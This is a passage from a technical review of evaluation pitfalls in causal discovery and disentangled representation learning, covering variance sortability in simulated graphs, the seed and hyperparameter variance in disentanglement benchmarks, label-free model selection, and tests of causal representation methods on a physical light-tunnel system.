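In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) retrained DINOv2, a large self-supervised model that also matches different views of a picture, with cropping as the only alteration. Given enough training data, the encoder was about as good as one trained with the full set of distortions, though cropping is itself a strong alteration, since the encoder has to give similar vectors to different parts of a scene. They also argue that experiments on a small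 computing budget can lead to quite different conclusions about which ingredients are necessary. For several years, many researchers had taken the 2020 results to mean that methods of this kind need strong, hand-designed distortions. Those results still apply to a laboratory that trains on a few thousand medical scans, but not to self-supervised learning in general.

### Variance order in simulated causal graphs

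The most thoroughly studied case of a preparation step changing a comparison comes from causal discovery, where the variables are already known (for example, the concentrations of eleven proteins) and the algorithm infers which ones influence which. Although these algorithms learn a graph rather than a representation, the case is relevant because some methods for causal representation learning use parts of them to find the graph between their learned factors.

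Researchers usually test the algorithms on simulated data, because the true graph is then known. They draw a random graph and compute each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some noise of its own. Suppose A is pure noise with variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise with variance 1. B then has variance 2. Many algorithms choose the graph that leaves the least variance unexplained:

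- If A causes B, the variance of A (1) and the part of B that A cannot predict (1) add up to 2.
- If B causes A, the variance of B (2) and the part of A that B cannot predict (0.5) add up to 2.5.

The algorithm picks the correct direction. If someone records A in units ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100. The totals become 101 for the correct direction and 52 for the wrong one, so the algorithm reverses the arrow. If someone standardises both variables, both totals are 1.5 and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two directions. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, proved that with two variables, this criterion always points the arrow from the lower variance to the higher one.

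Reisach and colleagues then showed that this answer is nearly always right in common simulations. A variable gets variance from all its causes, and researchers typically draw the weights at random between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, with either sign. Two thirds of the weights therefore exceed 1 in absolute value, which normally makes the effect more variable than the cause. They defined varsortability as the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and a value of 0.5 means that the variances are uninformative. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations.

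Sortnregress is a deliberately simple algorithm designed to test how well a method can perform by relying on variance alone. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses a sparse regression to decide which of the earlier variables influence each later one. On raw data it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods that search for the graph by gradient descent. After standardising, it was no better than picking a random order. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in every variable also became far worse, while the version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise improved.

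Sorting also worked in nonlinear simulations. Reisach and colleagues drew an arrow from every variable to every variable with higher variance, and counted how many of the resulting graph's predictions about interventions were wrong. For one type of sparse graph, the average was 7.7 errors, against 27.9 for a random order. For one type of dense graph, it was 7.6, against 59.5 for a random order.

Standardising does not remove every trace of the simulation. Take a chain in which X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, with all weights and noise variances equal to 1. The variances are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, and the correlation between X₂ and X₃ is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. It rises along the chain because the inherited variance grows while each variable's own noise stays the same size. Standardising leaves correlations unchanged, so anyone can guess the direction by looking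 for the end where they are stronger. In random chains with typical weights, the researchers compared this rule with sorting by variance:

| Length of chain | Sorting by variance, raw data | Sorting by variance, standardised | Comparing correlations, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 97.5% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| 5 variables | 98.7% | 50.2% | 86.6% |
| 10 variables | 99.4% | 50.0% | 97.0% |

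In theory, observational data from such a chain with Gaussian noise do not determine its direction. The rule succeeds only because the simulation draws all the weights and noise levels from the same distributions, and there is no reason to expect this in real systems. In measurements of eleven signalling proteins, the average varsortability was 0.57. No algorithm clearly outperformed the others on these data, and most did about as well as a random order or a graph without arrows.

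### Is variance order the whole explanation?

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, accept that the methods do badly on standardised data but dispute the reason. They built an example with three variables, whose variances of 0.5, 1.125 and about 1.53 increase in causal order. Varsortability is therefore 1, and sorting by variance would give the right order. But the true graph leaves a total variance of 2.00 unexplained, while a graph with one arrow reversed leaves only 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million samples each, NOTEARS and the equal-noise version of GOLEM returned the wrong graph every time. Ng, Huang and Zhang proved that a whole range of weights and noise levels has the same effect. They also proved that the true graph can have the best score when varsortability is low.

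Their explanation is that standardising breaks an assumption of the methods. The least-squares criterion is known to find the true graph when all variables have equal or nearly equal noise variances. In the chain above, the noise variances are all 1 before standardising but 1, 1/2 and 1/3 afterwards, because standardising divides each by the variable's total variance. The imbalance is much greater in larger graphs, where a method that assumes equal noise should not be expected to work. For graphs with 50 variables and a degree of 4, one of the settings in the earlier study, the largest noise variance after standardising was on average about 2,079 times the smallest.

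The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests, because the noise becomes so unequal exactly when variance builds up along the graph. But they have different implications for the methods. If Ng and colleagues are right, the methods score poorly on standardised data because the data violate their assumptions, and the score on raw data was a fair test under those assumptions. That does not help a biologist whose variables have arbitrary units and unknown noise levels, because under either explanation the published scores relied on a scale that the biologist does not have.

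The reply is stronger for the version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise. On raw data with a varsortability of 0.97, this version made about 120 errors when it started from an empty graph, whereas returning the empty graph would have caused only 50. PC and FGES, two older methods that do not depend on scale, made about 1.6 and 0.6 errors. High varsortability clearly did not make GOLEM accurate here. When the researchers started it from the graph that FGES had found, it did well on both raw and standardised data. They attribute this dependence on the starting point to an objective with many poor local solutions, which would make the poor result an optimisation failure. The dependence also means that the good results in the original GOLEM paper owed much to starting this version from the solution of the equal-noise version.

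Another such detail is the threshold below which an algorithm deletes weak arrows. Many papers use 0.3, which suits simulations where no true weight is smaller than 0.5. With 15 variables and a million samples, NOTEARS made an average of 2.7 errors at a threshold of 0.05 and 0.4 errors at 0.2. When the true weights were smaller, a threshold of 0.3 removed real arrows. Ng and colleagues point out that the usual comparison with older methods may not be completely fair, because the threshold builds in knowledge of how the data were simulated.

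### A toolkit with the control built in

*Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) turns this criticism into a routine check. Its toolkit, DTCD, generates time series with known causal graphs, records the varsortability of every dataset and offers a standardised version. It also includes two control algorithms, one that sorts by variance and one that uses a random order. Ferdous and Gani added this audit after reviewers questioned an earlier version of the benchmark.

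The audit changed how the paper's own results looked. The leading method was DYNOTEARS, which adapts NOTEARS to time series. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are real.

| Algorithm | Raw data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

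On raw data, DYNOTEARS led the best competing method by 0.23. After standardising, the lead shrank to 0.05, and retuning DYNOTEARS on the standardised data recovered less than 0.01. The scores of methods that do not depend on scale did not change. In data with seasonal cycles, DYNOTEARS fell from 0.79 to 0.46, but in series with a trend the effect vanished because the trend's own variance hid the pattern.

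A random order scores high because most arrows in these graphs run from an earlier moment to a later one, so time already gives their direction. Only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph connect variables at the same moment, where the variance order can help. The graphs are also small, with at most eight variables. A score of 0.82 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, as the random-order control shows.

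However, standardising everything is not a safe default, because it can remove useful information. In *Sortability of Time Series Data*, Lohse and Wahl (2024) argue that the scale of physical measurements can hold real information about causes. In data from the Causal Chamber, a laboratory apparatus with a known causal structure, they found that variance increased along the causal order, with a varsortability close to 1. Simulated climate data from a 2019 competition averaged about 0.9. For a set of river measurements, the paper's abstract describes varsortability as high, which contradicts the value close to zero in its introduction. A value near zero would also be informative, because an algorithm could sort the variables by decreasing variance. Calculating varsortability requires the true graph, so a researcher with new data has to decide on other grounds whether the units are meaningful.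 For example, it may be worth comparing three temperatures in the same unit on their original scale, but not a temperature, a price and a weight.

### Standardising the hidden factors

In causal representation learning, the factors are hidden, so their scale affects the method only through the observations. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, tested whether that scale matters. They simulated five or ten factors that influence one another and passed them through a random neural network to produce 20 or 100 observed variables. For each factor, they also generated data in which an intervention changed that factor. Their contrastive method trains an encoder to distinguish the normal data from the intervened data, using a final layer with the mathematical form that the theory predicts. It uses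 a penalty from NOTEARS to find the graph between the factors.

Varsortability averaged 0.92 with ten factors, so the simulation had the same weakness as the simulations in causal discovery. To check that their method didn't exploit this, Buchholz and colleagues standardised the factors before mixing them and repeated the experiment, with a plain variational autoencoder as a baseline. Each cell gives the result before and after standardising.

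| Factors, observed variables | Contrastive method, MCC | Contrastive method, errors in graph | Variational autoencoder, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 20 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 1.8 → 2.6 | 0.57 → 0.04 |
| 5, 100 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 1.0 → 1.4 | 0.68 → 0.10 |
| 10, 20 | 0.93 → 0.90 | 3.6 → 9.6 | 0.72 → 0.29 |
| 10, 100 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 1.6 → 2.8 | 0.78 → 0.11 |

The paper describes the results as roughly similar, which is accurate for the factors the contrastive method recovered. The method's MCC never fell by more than 0.03, so the encoder evidently did not need the original variances. The graphs were less stable, and their average number of errors rose in all four settings and nearly tripled in one, although these averages come from only a few runs and are uncertain.

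The autoencoder's collapse is the largest effect in the table, and the paper does not discuss it. One possible cause is that β was not adjusted for the change in scale. Standardising shrank most of the factors, which probably made the observations vary less. The reconstruction error would then have counted for less relative to the penalty, and the autoencoder may have stopped using most of its code. If so, retuning β might have restored part of its score. With β unchanged, the contrastive method's lead over the autoencoder in the first setting is far larger on standardised factors than on raw ones, although the contrastive method's own recovery of the factors hardly changed.

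## How much of a score comes from the method, and how much from settings and chance?

Many published comparisons change the method, the settings and the seeds together, so readers can't tell which of them produced a higher score. Separating their effects requires training every method at every setting with many seeds. Locatello and colleagues did this in the 2019 paper that contains the impossibility theorem. They studied disentanglement, the attempt to give each ground-truth factor its own entry in the code, and trained six objectives at six regularisation strengths each, with 50 seeds, on seven image datasets. The resulting 12,600 models took about two and a half years of GPU time to train.

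All six objectives are based on the variational autoencoder. β-VAE raises the weight on the usual penalty, and AnnealedVAE gradually lets the code hold more information during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the entries of the code, which they estimate in different ways. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the entries to be uncorrelated. Each objective has one main setting, such as β, that controls how strongly it regularises the code. The researchers chose six values for each setting before seeing the results and added none later, because extra tuning of one method would have biased the comparison.

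They scored the runs with six metrics. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test whether a simple classifier can tell from the codes which factor the researcher held fixed. The mutual information gap and the SAP score check whether each factor has one dominant entry in the code. Modularity and DCI Disentanglement check whether each entry depends on only one factor.

### Splitting up the variance

To illustrate the analysis, suppose a researcher trains models with two objectives, A and B, each at a weak and a strong setting, with two seeds per combination.

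| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A, strong | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B, weak | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B, strong | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

1. The overall average is 0.6, and the squared distances of the eight scores from it add up to 0.24. This is the total variation.
2. Predict each score from its objective alone. The best prediction is the objective's average, 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. The squared errors now add up to 0.16, so the objective explains a third of the variation.
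3. Predict each score from the objective and the strength together, using the average of its row. The squared errors fall to 0.08, so the two together explain two thirds.
4. The remaining third is the difference between runs that share an objective and a strength. Only the seed can account for it.

Locatello and colleagues did this calculation for each of the 42 pairs of dataset and metric, with 1,800 runs in each. On average, the objective alone explained 37% of the variance, and the objective and strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the remaining 41% or so.

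They conclude that the objective seems to matter less than the settings and the seed. This is true of the settings and the seed combined, which explain 63%. Separately, the objective explains more (37%) than the strength setting (22%) and only slightly less than the seed (41%).

The objective's 37% share of the variance is substantial. If the objective had made no difference, the six group averages would have explained about 0.3% of the variance in 1,800 runs by chance. With only two objectives, whose scores followed bell curves of equal width, a 37% share would mean that a random run of the better one beat a random run of the worse one about 86% of the time. With six, objectives ranked next to each other differ by less, and the study found none that was consistently best. On Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars, the ranges of scores overlapped heavily, and a lucky run at a bad strength often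 beat an unlucky run at a good one.

### What the averages hide

The shares vary greatly between datasets. The table shows the published percentages averaged over the six metrics. Three of the datasets are versions of dSprites, one with random colours, one with a noisy background, and one with a background cut from Munch's *The Scream*. SmallNORB contains pictures of toys.

| Dataset | Objective alone | Objective and strength | Left to the seed |
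|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |

The differences between datasets are even larger for single metrics. The objective explains 89% of the variance in the BetaVAE score on Scream-dSprites and 1% on Cars3D. A researcher who tested only one dataset would have concluded that the choice of method matters most if that dataset was SmallNORB, or that chance does if it was Noisy-dSprites.

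A high share for the objective can come largely from one bad method rather than a clear ranking of all six. AnnealedVAE, for example, performed poorly on Scream-dSprites. The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. A wider range of strengths would have given the strength a larger share, and a more diverse set of methods would probably have done the same for the objective. The percentages also don't measure how far apart the scores are, so the seed can account for nearly all of a spread that is too small to matter.

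This dependence shows in the extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020). It raised the number of models to over 14,000 by adding MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm, and it added a seventh metric, which measures how much a code changes when other factors change. The text repeats the earlier averages of 37% and 59%, but the percentages in the new table average 43% and 64%. Most of the increase comes from the new metric, for which the objective explains between 43% and 87% of the variance. On the robot photographs, the seed accounts for about 31% of the variance in the original six metrics, less than the earlier average.

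Part of the variation in scores attributed to the seed could be measurement error, because the metrics use random samples of images. This seems to be a minor problem here. When the researchers computed the scores twice with 10,000 examples, the two rankings of the models were similar. The rankings were much less stable with 100 examples.

### The mean of a code or a sample from it

A small choice, whether to measure random samples of the code or their mean, reversed one finding. Variational autoencoders train on the samples, and several of the six objectives try to make the entries of these samples independent, but researchers usually use the mean as the representation.

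Locatello and colleagues measured how strongly the entries depended on one another in both the samples and the means. They encoded 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the codes, and computed its total correlation, which is zero when the entries are uncorrelated. For two entries with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²). As the regularisation grew stronger, total correlation generally fell in the samples but rose in the means. So researchers studying the same trained networks could conclude that the penalty reduces dependence or increases it, depending on which version they checked.

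A numerical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the means of two entries each have variance 0.1 and their covariance is 0.08, so their correlation is 0.8. The encoder then adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each entry. The covariance stays at 0.08, but each variance rises to 1, so the correlation between the samples is only 0.08. The total correlation is 0.51 for the means and 0.003 for the samples. The encoder can therefore reduce a penalty on the samples by adding noise, without making the means less correlated.

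DIP-VAE-I was the exception. It penalizes the covariance of the means, and their total correlation stayed low. The choice between means and samples also affects published scores. The mutual information gap was originally computed on samples, but Locatello and colleagues computed it on means, so the same trained network can have two different scores under the same metric name.

### Picking a good run without labels

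If seeds and settings matter this much, it makes sense to train many models and keep the best. Choosing the best with any of the six metrics requires the true factors, which unsupervised learning is meant to do without. Someone with new, unlabelled images therefore needs another way to tell a good run from a bad one.

Locatello and colleagues found no regularisation strength that was reliably good across datasets. They also compared disentanglement scores with quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error and the value of the training objective. They found some correlations, but no pattern that held across datasets.

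The remaining option was to find good settings on a labelled dataset and transfer them to an unlabelled one. To test this, the researchers picked a seed, a metric and a dataset at random, and found which objective and strength scored highest. They took an already trained model with that objective and strength but a different seed, and checked whether it scored at least as well as a randomly chosen model. They averaged the results over 10,000 random draws.

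| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A result of 50% would mean that the careful choice was no better than a random pick, though the break-even point may be slightly higher because ties count as successes. Carrying settings to a new dataset therefore helped only a little, and hardly at all when the metric changed too. Good settings did carry over from dSprites to its coloured version, but the two datasets are almost the same. Reaching 80.7% requires labels for the dataset in question, and even then a model with the chosen settings scored lower than a random model about one time in five, because a good setting can have an unlucky seed.

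Transfer between metrics is weak because the metrics measure different things. In the extended study, Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally well disentangled. The first has a mutual information gap of 0.66 and the second 0.33, but the second scores higher on DCI Disentanglement, by 0.94 to 0.77. The mutual information gap penalises a factor that is spread over several entries, while DCI Disentanglement penalises an entry that mixes several factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a short summary for practitioners, calls unsupervised model selection an open challenge.

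### What the study held constant

Every run used the same convolutional encoder, the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 64 images, 300,000 training steps and a code with ten entries. Fixing these choices made the comparison of objectives cleaner, but the study therefore doesn't measure how much the architecture or training settings matter. If those choices had also varied, the total variance would probably have been larger, and the objective's share of it smaller.

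A shared training setup may also suit some methods better than others. The original β-TCVAE experiments used batches of 2,048 images and the original DIP-VAE experiments used 400, though some evidence suggests that β-TCVAE also works with small batches. The researchers had to implement all the methods and metrics themselves because few official implementations existed. They left out one term of DIP-VAE-II for which the original paper gave no details.

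The images were also a limitation because they were small and mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors that each took a limited number of equally likely values. In real photographs, factors such as place and lighting tend to vary together. The robot photographs in the extended study are more realistic, but their factors are still independent.

### Agreement between runs as a substitute for labels

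Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to choose models without labels. They start from the finding by Rolínek and colleagues that variational autoencoders tend to line up with particular directions of variance. Runs that line up this way should learn the same code, apart from the order and sign of the entries, while runs that don't can mix the factors in many different ways. A run is therefore probably good if its code matches those of other runs of the same model.

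Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), trains models with several seeds at each setting and compares them in pairs. For each pair, it builds a table of similarities between the entries of one model's code and those of the other's. For each row and column, it squares the largest similarity and divides by the sum of that row or column. The pair's score is the average of these values over all entries that carry information, and a model's score is the median over its pairs.

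If the similarities are plain correlations, two runs that both separate brightness and angle have one correlation of 1 and one of 0 in every row and column. Their score is 1²/(1 + 0) = 1. If one run's code is rotated by 45 degrees, every correlation is 0.71, and the score drops to 0.71²/(0.71 + 0.71), or about 0.35.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, most of which came from the 2019 study. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings of four label-based metrics, or 0.60 when they compared each model with runs at all settings. The label-based metrics correlated with one another only slightly more strongly, at 0.67. UDR also predicted usefulness in two applications. Its rank correlation was 0.80 with the fairness of a classifier trained on the codes, and 0.56 with how quickly an agent learned a task. By contrast, Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable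 link between disentanglement scores and the number of labelled examples a classifier needs.

Label-based metrics also assume one correct list of factors, but Duan and colleagues argue that there may be several. For example, hue and saturation describe a colour just as well as amounts of red, green and blue do, but a metric based on one description will penalise a model that learns the other. UDR doesn't penalise either, provided the runs agree.

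Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that they're correct, though. If a dataset led every run to mix the same two factors in the same way, UDR would give them all high scores. The paper also acknowledges that the method cannot recognise a single good model among bad ones, often favours models that find only some of the factors, and requires users to train many seeds. Five comparisons per model worked reasonably well in one test on dSprites, with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.61 for 45 comparisons.

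### A few labels or pairs of pictures

It may be easier to allow a few labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models on four datasets to find out how many labels are needed. They computed the mutual information gap and DCI Disentanglement on only 100 labelled images, and both generally ranked the models much as the full test did. For dSprites, 100 images are 0.01% of the data. The SAP score was less reliable with so few labels, probably because computing it requires training classifiers. In Cars3D, one factor has 183 possible values, more than the number of labelled images.

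Selection still worked with imprecise labels, both when the researchers grouped each factor into at most five values and when they replaced 10% of the labels at random. Labelling only two factors made selection somewhat worse. They advise labelling more factors coarsely instead of fewer factors exactly.

They then asked whether the same 100 labels would be more useful in training. They chose among 36 models per objective in both cases, so neither approach got more tuning. Training with the labels won in 70.5% of trials, but when only two factors had labels, each approach won half the time. An encoder trained only on the labelled images did worse than both.

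Paired images can take the place of labels. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) used pairs that differ in some factors and share the rest, such as two nearby frames of a video. They proved that, under certain assumptions and with unlimited data, knowing how many factors changed, but not which ones, is enough to learn a disentangled representation. The impossibility theorem does not apply here because the pairs contain information that single images do not.

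In practice the number is often unknown, so their algorithm estimates it. It measures how much each entry of the code differs between the two images, and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest difference. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.1, the threshold is 1.6, so the algorithm treats the first two entries as shared and averages each one across the two images to make it equal in both. The researchers trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, and report that they could learn disentangled codes reliably and choose among models without any labels. The algorithm relies on some factors staying the same within each pair, however. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general theory of what different kinds of weak supervision can guarantee, including labels for some factors, matched pairs, and pairs ranked by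 the value of a factor.

### Seeds in recent studies

Seeds still cause large differences in recent work. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that β-VAE's DCI score on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds. FactorVAE's score on Shapes3D varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.031. But *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.082 for the same method, dataset and metric, so a method's sensitivity to seeds can also differ between studies.

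The second of these papers compares eight methods, some of which use other kinds of generative network. On Shapes3D, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have average DCI scores of 0.611 and 0.613, with standard deviations around 0.1, so these scores don't justify ranking one above the other. Across all eight methods, the averages range from 0.284 to 0.837. When the variance analysis is applied to these published averages and standard deviations, the method accounts for about 85% of the variance. This is not directly comparable with the 37% from 2019, because the table has one result per method instead of results for a range of strengths, and the methods differ in more than their objective. But it suggests that chance matters most in comparisons between closely related methods.

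Choosing which runs to report also remains a problem. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained every model with ten seeds but, for each family of models, reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. The paper describes this as a best-case protocol and a limitation. Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to the learned code. In *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026), which applies the method to climate data, reconstruction error varied by less than 1% across 50 seeds, but the researchers had to compare the codes themselves to find out whether they were equally stable.

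It may be possible to spot bad runs early. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) studied 25 training runs of diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. The runs fell into two groups, and disentanglement early in training correlated with the final result at 0.52 to 0.83, depending on the metric and the weighting of the loss. Researchers could save computing time by stopping unpromising runs, but measuring disentanglement early still requires labels.

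Some codes are fairly repeatable without any selection. *One latent to fit them all* (2025) trained ten variational autoencoders with identical settings on cosmological simulations. After matching the codes' entries for order and sign, it found an average correlation of 0.84 between models, with no pair below 0.6.

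## Do causal methods with recovery guarantees work on a simple physical system?

Researchers usually test causal methods with recovery proofs on data simulated to fit the proofs' assumptions, so good results are weak evidence about data from real instruments. Gamella and colleagues instead built a physical system meant to be so simple that any general-purpose method should work on it. They knew its true factors because they set the values themselves. They tried one method from each of three families, using the original code as far as possible and getting help from the methods' developers. All three did badly, though probably for different reasons.

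### The light tunnel

The light tunnel is a long chamber with a lamp at one end. The light passes through two polarising filters on rotating frames before it reaches a camera. A computer sets the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two filters, θ₁ and θ₂. These five settings are the ground-truth factors. The outputs are photographs and sensor readings. The sensors measure the light at three positions, the current the lamp draws, and the angles of the filters.

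The physics is well understood. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LED settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters multiply the light by cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). This factor is 1 when the filters are aligned and 0.25 when they are 60 degrees apart. When they are nearly 90 degrees apart, the colours also shift, because the filters do not dim every wavelength equally. Angles of 10 and 40 degrees dim the light exactly as much as angles of 40 and 70 degrees, so the separate values of θ₁ and θ₂ must affect the image less than their difference does.

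The tunnel differs from most simulations in its noise. The lamp regulates its brightness by switching on and off about 2,000 times a second, which interferes with the sensors, and the sensors also add noise. The strength of the camera noise depends on the filter angles. The same settings can therefore give slightly different pictures, and the difference is not simply a random number added to each pixel.

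A computer chooses the settings, so the researchers could impose any causal relations among them. The experiment therefore tests the mixing function realistically, but it does not realistically test assumptions about how the factors influence one another. Gamella and colleagues also point out that a method that fails on this system will probably fail on harder ones, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

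### A noiseless copy and a supervised check

A method with a recovery guarantee can fail in two ways. The data may break one of the proof's assumptions (misspecification), which calls for a more general theory. Alternatively, the data may meet the assumptions but training may not reach the solution that the theory describes (optimisation failure), which calls for better engineering.

To help tell them apart, the researchers repeated each experiment on simulated data. Their simulator takes the same five settings and calculates the sensor readings from physical formulas, while a small neural network trained on 108,900 separate photographs produces the pictures. The simulator adds no noise, so the same settings always give the same output. If a method works on the simulated data but not on the real data, the real mixing function probably breaks an assumption. If it fails on both, noise cannot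 be the main cause, and training becomes the most likely one. The comparison is imperfect because the simulator also removes some fine detail, such as reflections from the filter frames.

They also had to check that the photographs contain the information, so they trained a small network on 5,000 labelled pictures and tested it on 500. It predicted the settings with an R² of 0.976 on the data for two of the methods and 0.914 on the data for the third.

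The 0.976 is weaker evidence than it looks. That dataset pools six equal groups of pictures, and in five of them an intervention shifts one factor by between 1 and 2 units. The factors' own noise has a variance of only 0.01 to 0.02, so nearly all the variation comes from the shifts. For a factor that no other factor influences, a network that only recognised which group a picture belonged to would reach an R² between about 0.87 and 0.98. The other results are better evidence. In the third method's data, the settings vary over their whole range, which makes it much harder to score well by recognising groups. The multiview method's own picture encoder, when trained with labels, recovered the two angles with an R² of 0.993.

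### The contrastive method: good on simulated pictures only

The contrastive method, which Buchholz and colleagues tested with standardised factors, learns to distinguish normal data from data with an intervention. It assumes that the factors influence one another linearly with Gaussian noise, that there is a separate intervention on each factor, and that the mixing function is deterministic. The tunnel data met the first two conditions by design, with 10,000 pictures for each of the five interventions and 10,000 with no intervention.

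| | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.285 ± 0.054 | 0.891 ± 0.005 |
| Errors in the causal graph | 7.6 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |

To score each learned graph, the researchers kept only as many of its arrows as the true graph has. Each missing arrow is then matched by a false one, so two errors mean a single misplaced or reversed arrow. On the simulated data, all five runs were within two errors of the true graph. On the real data, the five runs produced very different graphs.

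An MCC of 0.285 is poor but probably not pure chance. Joshi and colleagues show that a random code has an MCC on the order of √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of code entries and n the number of samples. For five entries and 6,000 test pictures, this is about 0.02. The encoder must have captured some information about the factors, although correlations among the factors also raise the score.

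This looks like a misspecification failure. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise in the mixing process, and suggest that noise makes the interventions too hard to detect in the code. That is the most likely explanation, but the simulated pictures differ from the real ones in other ways too. They lack the fine reflections, and a small neural network generates them, much as a random network generated the data in the method's original experiments. Gradually adding realistic noise to the simulated pictures would show whether noise alone is enough to make the method fail.

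### The multiview method: colours but not angles

The multiview method relies on several sets of measurements that have some factors in common, and it should recover these shared factors as a block. Its theory holds for almost any smooth distribution of the factors, provided the mixing functions are smooth and invertible.

In the tunnel, the photographs are one view and depend on all five factors. A second view combines the current with the readings of the first two pairs of light sensors, and depends only on the three colours. Each of the two angle sensors is a separate view that depends on a single angle and follows it almost perfectly. The researchers paired the photographs with each of the other views in turn. As in the method's original image experiments, they specified which code entries the views should share instead of letting the method learn this.

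They then trained a nonlinear probe to predict each factor from the shared entries and averaged the R² over the encoders of the two views. The table gives the results from the hyperparameter search for one typical configuration.

| Views paired with the photographs | Red | Green | Blue | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and light sensors (colours shared) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
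| First angle sensor (θ₁ shared) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Second angle sensor (θ₂ shared) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The method recovered the colours fairly well. Its average of 0.38 for the angles is harder to excuse, because the angle sensor measures them almost directly. If the sensor's encoder had kept the angle perfectly and the picture encoder had lost it completely, the average would still have been about 0.5, so even the sensor's encoder seems to have lost part of it. A likely reason is that the objective rewards the two encoders for agreeing. As long as the picture encoder doesn't represent the angle, representing it in the sensor's encoder doesn't improve their agreement.

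The encoders were capable of the task, since the same picture encoder reached 0.993 and the sensor encoders reached 0.998 when the researchers trained them with labels. Results on noiseless data were also about the same as on real data. Both findings suggest an optimisation failure in which training settles on the colours, easily visible in the separate red, green and blue channels, and misses the faint traces of the angles.

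### The erratum, and what R² can mean when factors are linked

The 0.64 for θ₂ in the top row seems to mean that the colour code has kept information that it should have discarded. That doesn't follow, because the colours themselves may predict θ₂. Yao, Huang and colleagues, in *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (2025), work through the case in which one factor causes another, Z₂ = aZ₁ + e, where e is independent noise. An encoder that captures only Z₁, and captures it perfectly, still predicts Z₂ with

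R² = a²·Var(Z₁) / (a²·Var(Z₁) + Var(e)).

With a = 1, Var(Z₁) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.5, this is 0.67. The code contains no information about Z₂ beyond what Z₁ provides, yet its score for Z₂ is similar to the one in the table.

Pooling the interventions has a similar effect, even for factors that do not influence each other. An intervention shifts θ₁ in one sixth of the pictures. That chance rises to one third if the colours show that none of the three colour interventions is active, and falls to zero if they show that one is. This alone lets a perfect colour code predict θ₁ with an R² of nearly 0.2.

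An erratum to the light-tunnel paper corrected how version 2 interpreted R², after a discussion with Francesco Locatello, one of the multiview method's developers. When the factors are linked, an R² above zero for a factor outside the shared block does not by itself count against the method. The method succeeds if the shared factors score close to 1 and the others score clearly lower. By this standard, it partly succeeds on the colours but still fails on the angles. Gamella and colleagues state in their ICML 2025 abstract that all the methods fail to recover the factors, which overstates the failure on the colours.

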